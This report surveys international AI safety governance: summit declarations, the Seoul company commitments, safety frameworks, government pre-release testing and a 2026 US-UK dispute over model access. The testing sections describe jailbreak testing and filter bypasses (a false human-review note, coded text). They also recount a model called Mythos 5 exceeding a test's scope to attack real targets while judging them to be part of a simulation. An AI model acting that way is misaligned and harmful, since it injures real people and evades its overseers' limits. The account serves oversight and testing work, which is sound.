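Neither the United States nor China signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Google and Meta did not sign either, and Amazon and xAI are on neither list. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth. Josh Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, doubted how effective the commitments could be without the two leading AI nations and said it was unclear how they would be enforced.

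Within a week, the United States had signed another declaration, on the security of the chips, minerals, energy and ports on which AI depends. The State Department announced this San Francisco Declaration on 15 November as part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to reduce reliance on Chinese supplies. The other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. According to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, the declaration sets up cooperation but no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export limits. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from a Chinese newspaper, called the group an "exclusive small circle". Like the Paris declaration, the San Francisco Declaration is non-binding, but its purpose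 is to protect the signatories' access to AI technology, whereas the Paris text is about making the models safe.

### The case for wide, thin texts

A declaration that requires little of its signatories can include governments that would refuse anything stronger. China, for example, signed the Bletchley declaration alongside the United States, its main rival. Both governments accepted in writing that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm, partly because of problems with controlling it. This gives diplomats an agreed starting point and makes it harder for either government to later dismiss the subject as the other's propaganda. However, China did not join either of the Seoul texts.

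Regular summits also create deadlines. The companies at Seoul promised to publish their safety frameworks before the French summit, and scientists prepared their report for the same date. A deadline was not enough for the ministers' proposals on thresholds, because nobody in particular was responsible for them. Each company, by contrast, had a document to publish under its own name, and the scientific report had a chair and a writing group.

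A third benefit, slower to arrive, is a shared vocabulary. The Bletchley Declaration referred cautiously to "unintended issues of control". At Seoul, governments described deception and self-copying, and the 2026 Paris text refers plainly to "loss of control" and models' "growing autonomy". Officials who use the same terms can at least compare tests and incident reports. But the more direct language came from smaller groups, and the United States and China, the governments that most need to understand each other, have not both endorsed such a text.

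Critics object that such texts take the place of action, and the record partly supports this. Governments put off their harder ideas from Bletchley to Seoul and from Seoul to Paris, where the agenda had changed. The British government also announced thresholds as an achievement when the text described them only as an ambition. Each summit gave ministers something to present at home. It is less clear that the declarations prevented anything stronger, since there is no sign that the 28 countries at Bletchley would have agreed on a binding rule without the declaration.

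A few of the postponed ideas eventually returned. In 2023, participants discussed an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. Three years later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several smaller developers committed to shutdown mechanisms for their own models. Their commitment applies more widely than the 2023 idea, but they did not promise that the mechanisms would be infallible.

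## What companies promised at Seoul in 2024

Sixteen companies promised to set their own risk thresholds and publish them before the next summit. Britain and South Korea, the joint hosts, announced these promises as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, a day before ministers at Seoul set out their plan to look for thresholds.

The two governments announced the commitments but did not sign them, and they gained no power to enforce them. As with the White House commitments, companies are bound only by their own word. In *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly reported asking the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough and when mandatory ones would follow. The ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and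 Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist leading the international report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously" need regulation alongside them.

### Who signed and who did not

The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Nine of them had already made the White House commitments. Six of the other seven came from outside the United States: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China.

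Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty. They were the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

The most important companies that have not signed are Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not done so by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of company ratings by an American non-profit. Moonshot and Tencent are not among the twenty signatories either. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) recounts that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, so a lack of invitations does not explain their absence.

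In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic counterpart, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, under an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry. Like the Seoul signatories, they promise to red-team their models and be open about the models' limits, sometimes in identical language, and they go further on data security and open-source models. But the Chinese text does not share Seoul's focus on red lines and what a company will do when a model reaches one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to boost the economy.

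### The eight clauses

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit, a document in which a developer says which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also repeats the eight White House commitments almost item by item. The new material is in eight numbered clauses, each of which leaves an important decision to the company.

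| Clause | What the company promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks before release and throughout a model's life | Whether to do so before and during training, and when to consider outsiders' tests |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to monitor how close its models come | Where the thresholds lie, and how far to consult its government |
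| III | To explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | To have a process for models that reach a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy them | Whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to spend |
| VI | To keep to clauses I–V and assign people and resources to them | Who in the company has the last word |
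| VII | To tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, and to share more detail with "trusted actors" | What is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders help to assess its risks and its framework | Whether they help at all |

In Clause IV, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. This goes further than any of the earlier texts. The White House commitments contained no such promise, and the G7 code addressed the issue in only one sentence of its preamble.

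How much clause IV requires depends on the thresholds in clause II. These mark the point at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", but the clause does not specify who decides. The law firm Freshfields took it to mean the company itself. Under the commitments, a company should explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the thresholds. Thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements, but governments have not agreed on any thresholds.

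Under the preamble, companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its framework by November 2026, five of them that year, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

Several clauses mention a company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Eleven of the twenty signatories have their headquarters in the United States, three in China and none in Britain, although Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London. The British government, which did the most to bring about the commitments, therefore has no special claim to the confidential details that companies promise to share under clause VII.

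### An invented threshold, step by step

Suppose a developer writes in its framework that a model is intolerably dangerous if it enables people with no hacking training to shut down a town's water supply. Under clause I, the developer tests its new model before release. It builds a copy of a waterworks' control network and recruits forty people who have never hacked anything. Twenty get the model and twenty get only a search engine. After a week, three people with the model have stopped the pumps, and nobody without it has.

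It is debatable whether the model has crossed the threshold. Three beginners succeeded with the model, and nobody succeeded without it. But if three of the forty would have succeeded anyway, chance would have put all three in the model's group about one time in nine. The company could reasonably call the result inconclusive. Its framework doesn't specify how many successes out of twenty would cross the threshold, and clause II doesn't clearly require it to.

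Suppose the company accepts that the model has crossed the threshold. Under clause III, it trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter. Nobody succeeds when it repeats the trial, but a professional hacker it hired gets past the filter in two days. Under clause IV, the company may release the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. It reasons that the threshold is about untrained people and the hacker was a professional, so it releases the model. It publishes the trial results but leaves out the hacker's method, which clause VII allows because the method would help attackers. Under clause VIII, it states that no outside body took part in the assessment.

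A more cautious developer with the same threshold and the same results might cancel the release because it expects hackers to post their methods online, where any beginner could copy them. Both companies could say they had kept their promises.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

The testing laboratory METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had detailed frameworks before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). They had therefore met the main deadline before they signed, and those first three frameworks did not result from the commitments.

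A month after the February 2025 deadline, METR (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI had joined the first three, though xAI's framework was still a draft. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories. Publishing a framework did not always fulfil the commitments. Only six of the sixteen had fully met them, according to a civil society tracker cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

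The total was still twelve in METR's latest full count, in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR also left out IBM, which had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

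Some of the eight companies might argue that they have no obligations, because the commitments apply only to frontier AI and their own models have fallen behind. That argument is harder for Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai abroad) to make. The Future of Life Institute found that neither had published a framework by June 2026. Both have since launched models with strong hacking abilities.

Z.ai reported in August that its GLM-5.3 was better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting software flaws. It planned to withhold the weights for two weeks for further safety evaluation, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). In October Mistral announced a preview of Mistral Large 4, which it ranked among the world's top five models for cybersecurity. It said it would release the weights at the end of the month, after tests with security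 companies and state authorities.

Both companies were doing much of what clause I describes. But unless they have published frameworks since June, nobody outside the companies knows what test result would have led them to withhold the weights. The decision to release weights matters more for these two than for most signatories, because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

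### What the frameworks have in common

Most frameworks rest on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", under which a developer takes certain steps if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Typically, the developer first tests what the model can do without safeguards. If the model reaches a threshold, the developer adds the safeguards the framework prescribes and then assesses the remaining risk. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out further tests showing a model over a threshold.

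METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | – |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | – |
| A procedure for updates | 12 | – |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
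| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| A timetable for testing | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The elements that every company included are the least demanding ones, such as a procedure for updating its policies, which any software company has. A condition for halting development is more demanding because it could one day force a company to give up a product. Only six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A framework that lacks a threshold for abilities does not necessarily breach the commitments, because companies may also define thresholds by estimates of risk or by the strength of their safeguards.

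The companies' frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to supervise. Cohere's framework is unusual in focusing mainly on malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code.

Even on the same danger, companies measure different things. The versions that METR compared in December 2025 set these thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, some of them also covering radiological and nuclear ones:

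- Anthropic's was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
- OpenAI's was similar, but compared the model's help with the tools available in 2021.
- Amazon compared the model's help with other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search.
- xAI required its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

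These differences could change a decision about release. OpenAI compares a model against a fixed baseline, but Amazon's baseline rises as public tools improve, so a model has to offer more help to cross Amazon's threshold even if the danger to the public has grown. xAI's test measures whether a model refuses, so a highly capable model passes as long as it refuses reliably. Another xAI threshold allows release if a model lies in fewer than half of the cases in a test that pressures it to lie.

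*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies had almost no process for discovering dangers outside their chosen categories. On loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply.

### Should companies set their own thresholds?

The main objection to the design is that each company writes the rules it must obey. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to set a threshold that its next model will not reach, or one so vague that nobody can show the model has reached it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the resulting thresholds as fragmented, ad hoc and supported by little justification. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition, and that most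 companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

Several companies also measured a model's risk against what competitors had already released. This makes sense for a single company, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful company's releases determine how much risk the others accept.

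Defenders reply that in 2024 nobody knew the right thresholds. A government that fixed one by law might have chosen the wrong ability to measure or a test that soon became obsolete, whereas companies could try different approaches and revise them. Publication would let outsiders compare the results. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. To some extent this has happened. METR could compare the thresholds for biological weapons only because the companies had published them, and legislators in the EU and California later built on the frameworks.

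The defence is stronger for some parts of the frameworks than for others. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies on 65 criteria and compared the median company with a hypothetical one that followed its peers' best practice on every criterion. On risk analysis, which includes thresholds, even the hypothetical company scored only 39%, against a median of 17%, which fits the view that the science is immature. On governance it scored 75%, against a median of 20%, so most companies had not adopted measures that at least one competitor had put in writing. Appointing internal auditors requires no new science, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving them.

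## Government testing of models before release

Clause VIII of the Seoul commitments lets each company decide whether outsiders help assess its models. Governments and companies had discussed the same question six months earlier, on the second day of the Bletchley summit. Ten countries and the EU took part: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Ten companies also took part: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration a day earlier but did not take part in this session.

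Its subject was pre-release testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the public can use it.

### What the participants acknowledged

The UK government published the outcome on 2 November 2023 as a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants acknowledged that the risks of new models should be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed". Governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", but only for models developed in their own countries and only as their laws allow. Under the statement, governments "will plan" to share test results with other countries where a model will be deployed, if they can do so safely. They also plan to work towards common testing methods and, "in due course", common standards.

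Companies accepted responsibility for designing and running their own safety tests, but none promised to give a model to a government. The participants set no rules on when testers should get a model, how long they may keep it, or what happens if the results are bad. The only milestone in the text is Britain's aim to have its new AI safety institute ready for the models of 2024.

The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* described this more boldly, as a "ground-breaking plan" agreed by countries and companies, and Sunak called it "a historic agreement". The participants had accepted in writing that governments have a part in testing, which was new. But they had acknowledged only that somebody should test models before release, and a company could accept that and still refuse access to every tester.

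Some of the governments present were less enthusiastic in the same announcement. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Germany was "interestedly taking notice" of the new British institute.

The restriction to models developed at home mattered more than it seemed to in 2023. Most of the companies in the session were American, so under the statement the US government was chiefly responsible for ensuring that their models were tested. Britain, which had organised the session and was building the first institute, could expect at most to be told the results.

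### How a test works

Before a release, the developer gives an institute access to a nearly finished model. Testers normally use it remotely, much as a customer would, so the weights stay with the company. For some tests the developer also switches off safeguards. If a model refuses to discuss viruses, for example, testers can't measure how much information it could provide to a determined user, who may later find a way past the refusals.

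The testers then set tasks and compare the model's scores with those of other models or human experts. To measure hacking ability, they often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which they hide a piece of text in a deliberately insecure computer system and ask the model to retrieve it. The model can type commands, read the output and try something else. Success is easy to verify because the model either returns the hidden text or does not.

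Testers check a model's safeguards by sending it requests it should refuse. They put each request inside a "jailbreak", wording meant to get around the model's training, and count how often the model answers.

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before release, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their reports cover hacking, biology, and software and AI development. For Claude they also tested the safeguards. Some of the tasks were public. The British institute wrote others and kept them private, because a developer could raise a model's score by training it on published tasks, without making it more capable in general.

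| Test | Model | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% | 35% |
| Public hacking challenges (US) | o1 | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" hacking tasks (UK) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 29% |
| "Apprentice" hacking tasks (UK) | o1 | 36% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 48% |
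| Software engineering (UK) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning (UK) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47% | 35% |

The American institute's public set had 40 hacking challenges. Claude solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14, but a gap of one task means very little. OpenAI's o1 solved 18, the most in the comparison, including three cryptography problems that no other model solved. On the British apprentice tasks, however, another model clearly beat o1. The choice of tasks can determine which model looks strongest, which is a good reason for two institutes to test the same model.

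American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks on Claude and in most cases got answers that the model should have withheld. British testers, who added jailbreaks of their own, could routinely get past the model's safeguards. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

Each company received the findings before releasing its model and decided for itself how to respond. Anthropic launched the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI launched o1 on 5 December. Neither institute could have delayed a launch, and they had no agreed standard for when a delay would be justified, because governments had not identified the risk thresholds that ministers had discussed at Seoul. The institutes could use a score of 36% on apprentice tasks to compare models, but not to determine whether a company should release one.

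The institutes published their reports after the models launched, four weeks later for Claude and about two weeks later for o1. They called the findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited. They gave scores and described the kinds of task but withheld the private tasks, so outsiders could repeat only part of the work.

### Weaknesses found and fixed

Testers can help a company most directly by finding a specific flaw it can fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release tests (*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Most of the published examples concern safeguards against misuse.

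In September 2025, Anthropic described several flaws that government testers had found in the filters it runs alongside its models to block help with dangerous weapons. The testers got past an early version by inserting a false note that a human had already reviewed the request. They also hid harmful exchanges in coded text that the filters failed to recognise. Anthropic patched the first flaw, but the second exposed a deeper problem, and the company redesigned part of the system.

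OpenAI published a similar account that month. The British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these led OpenAI to change its filters or how it enforced its policies. For this testing, OpenAI had given the institute two kinds of access that ordinary customers don't get: versions of its models without the usual refusals, and the internal reasoning of its safety monitors.

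The American institute found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take over the user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The testers found the flaws in the released product, but early access had helped them understand how it worked, so this was a success for continued access as much as for testing before release.

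All these accounts come from the companies or from people sympathetic to the institute, and a company has little reason to publicise a warning it ignored. Even so, an account that names a flaw and describes the specific repair is better evidence than a statement that testing was valuable.

### From reluctance to routine access

In April 2024, months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the British institute access to their models before release, and that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed anything close to it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy separate demands in every jurisdiction, and said that Meta's main relationship was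 with the American institute.

The British institute published its first test results in May 2024. They covered five unnamed models that were already available to the public.

Before Anthropic launched the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it let the UK AI Safety Institute test the model. The institute shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute under the two governments' memorandum of understanding. On 29 August, the US institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These provided for access to major new models before and after release, joint research, and advice to the companies on making their models safer. They were also memoranda of understanding, so they recorded what each side intended but gave the institute no power to demand a model.

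After that, testing became routine. By December 2025 the British institute had examined more than 30 advanced models, though some only after release. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to pre-release reviews in the United States. In 2025 the British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

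### A test that reached real people

As models became better at acting on their own, testing them became riskier. In July 2026 the British institute gave Mythos 5, an Anthropic model already in limited use, a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated network. The safeguards against hacking were off, and the testers had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was their standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

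The institute reported the incident on 4 August and has since stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests. On 23 October it published a longer investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). In one run, the model had attempted a supply-chain attack on targets unrelated to the exercise, meaning it tried to tamper with software they rely on.

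Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran it again. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave poor reasons for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

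This complicates every test of the kind the two institutes ran in 2024. If a model behaves badly in a simulation, its developer can argue that the model knew nobody would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to reject that argument and count the behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The two October reports also give the public much more detail than the 2024 score sheets did. The institute described its own mistake as well as the model's. It could do so partly because Anthropic cooperated, though that cooperation was in doubt by then.

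### The dispute of September and October 2026

The American government had started to control who could use the strongest models before it turned to Britain's testers. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). By July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

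On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that was available only to approved partners in a security programme called Project Glasswing. The Financial Times reported the following week that the British institute had not received the model, although comparable American bodies had. Kelly called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, which is true of the period since mid-2024, when the company began supplying its models.

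Anthropic did not explain the decision at first and did not link it to the July incident. Other companies were still giving the institute early access, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

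On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

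The security argument has some merit. A model that finds software flaws quickly is dangerous to anyone who has not yet repaired them, and the model or its findings might leak from any additional organisation given early access. But the delay was also bad for Britain, whose own systems needed the same repairs. The request was probably not long-standing policy either, since the American and British institutes had tested new models side by side in 2024.

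Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to these releases and described the request as the second blow to the institute within a month.

Anthropic appeared to be complying. It had written in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to more partners at home and abroad. Neither company would comment on the request. Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

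The British government worked mostly in private. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied Washington to restore access, according to the Telegraph, as reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The two governments disagreed about much else at the time. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just promised at the UN to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common safety standards, while President Trump argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves.

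On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access, and credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and company heads together. He said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

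Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. In practice the gap was longer, because Mythos 5.1 had been in use without a British test since 1 September, almost six weeks before the White House relented. Narayan's assurance was about future access and left open whether the institute would get Mythos 5.1 at all.

### Access that rests on goodwill

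The British institute cannot demand access to a model unless Parliament legislates. Until September 2026, access seemed to depend only on whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic found testing useful or good for their reputations. The dispute showed that access can also depend on a company's home government, which may object even when the company is willing.

Stan wrote that the White House had "asked" the companies, while Butcher wrote that it had "ordered" them. The difference hardly mattered. The same government had cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June, so the company had good reason to treat the message as more than a request.

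The United States probably didn't break any promise either. At Bletchley, each government had recognised a role in testing models developed in its own country, and had planned to share results only with countries where a model would be deployed. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Read literally, the 2023 statement supported Washington's claim to test the model first, and gave Britain no claim to see the model or the test results.

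Voluntary access still has advantages. Companies have let testers work with safeguards switched off and see the monitors' internal reasoning, whereas a company compelled by law might provide only the minimum and leave the rest to its lawyers. Companies also benefit because skilled testers find flaws for them for free. Britain recovered its access within weeks by lobbying, helped by its competent institute and close relationship with Washington. The other governments at the 2023 session, most of which had much less experience of testing frontier models, would have had less to bargain with.

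Now that the request has been withdrawn, American developers can again give Britain early access "without running afoul" of the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but they are not required to.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing firms become trusted suppliers and research neglected topics, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. The institute's testing software, Inspect, is free to use, and several other national institutes already use it. Britain could do all of this without an American company's permission, but would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

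Parliament could help in some cases by requiring a government test before a frontier model is sold in Britain. Developers that wanted British customers would have to submit to the test, and if Washington told an American company to refuse, it would be holding up that company's British sales. The law would have made no difference with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model in Britain.

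## Agreements between AI safety institutes and their international network

AI safety institutes depend on companies for access to unreleased models, but they can agree among themselves on how to test those models. They began making such agreements within months of their creation, first in pairs and then as a group of ten.

### The British and American memorandum

On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between their governments. The official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), describes what the two governments "intend" to do but gives no dates for doing it.

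| What the institutes intended | Public evidence that it happened |
|---|---|
| Develop a shared approach to evaluating models | Partial: they tested two models side by side in late 2024, each largely with its own tasks |
| Carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model | Yes: they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with Singapore in October and November 2024 |
| Collaborate on technical research | Yes: they wrote a joint paper on analysing the logs of tests |
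| Explore exchanges of staff | Hard to judge, because governments can explore an idea in private |
| Share information, within the law and their contracts | Yes: Britain passed on its results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 |

The agreements' record is fairly good, partly because their aims were modest. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* described a more ambitious agreement, to "share model access and enable expert talent transfers". The official summary does not mention sharing model access, and it refers only to exploring staff transfers. Donelan (2024), in *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, told Parliament two weeks after the signing that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches. Public evidence took longer to appear. The institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model a year after the first institute opened, and MLex's *First steps for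 world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* called the test one of the first real signs of collaboration.

The word "contracts" in the last intention means that the memorandum does not release an institute from a promise to a developer to keep its findings confidential. The developer can therefore decide what a partner government learns. The listed intentions also give neither country a right to test the other's models. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the British institute for a time, and the memorandum did not prevent this.

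### Other agreements between pairs of governments

Several similar agreements followed in 2024:

- **United States and EU.** In April the American institute and the European AI Office, the EU body responsible for general-purpose models, committed to starting a dialogue, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). Officials opened it in Washington on 11 July, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* records.
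- **Britain and Canada.** In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), announced on 20 May, the two countries promised to make secondments easier and to share computing power. Britain offered Canada's institute, which did not exist yet, part of its own priority access to a national computing facility.
- **Britain and Singapore.** A memorandum of 6 November covers research, standards, information sharing and the joint development of tests, according to MDDI's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024). MDDI is Singapore's digital ministry.
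- **EU and Singapore.** Officials formalised an arrangement on 20 November that includes joint testing of general-purpose models, as MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024) describes.

Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* also mentions a British partnership with France.

Britain and Canada renewed their agreement on 13 October 2026, the day after a British minister confirmed that the country's institute would keep its early access to American models. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets three priorities: common security standards, better information sharing, and wider technical cooperation. The most practical addition is that the two governments will pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their long-standing intelligence alliance with the United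 States, Australia and New Zealand. This lets officials discuss a dangerous AI ability without publishing it, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the agreement works.

The 2026 text makes a weaker commitment to staff exchanges than the 2024 text, in which the two countries said they "will put measures in place" for exchanges and secondments. They are now "exploring" staff exchanges, along with coordinated evaluations.

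### How the pairs became a network

On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed a short annex to their main declaration. The annex, published by the UK government as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), states a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". It lists steps that the signatories "may" take, such as exchanging tests and data, monitoring incidents and sharing information about models. The UK government used firmer language in its announcement, saying that the agreement had "committed nations to work together to launch" a network. A network did follow, probably because several signatories already had institutes and agreements to build on, as the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, pointed out.

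The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The membership has not changed since. Germany and Italy had endorsed the Seoul text but did not join. Kenya joined although it had not endorsed the text, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by CSIS, another American think tank.

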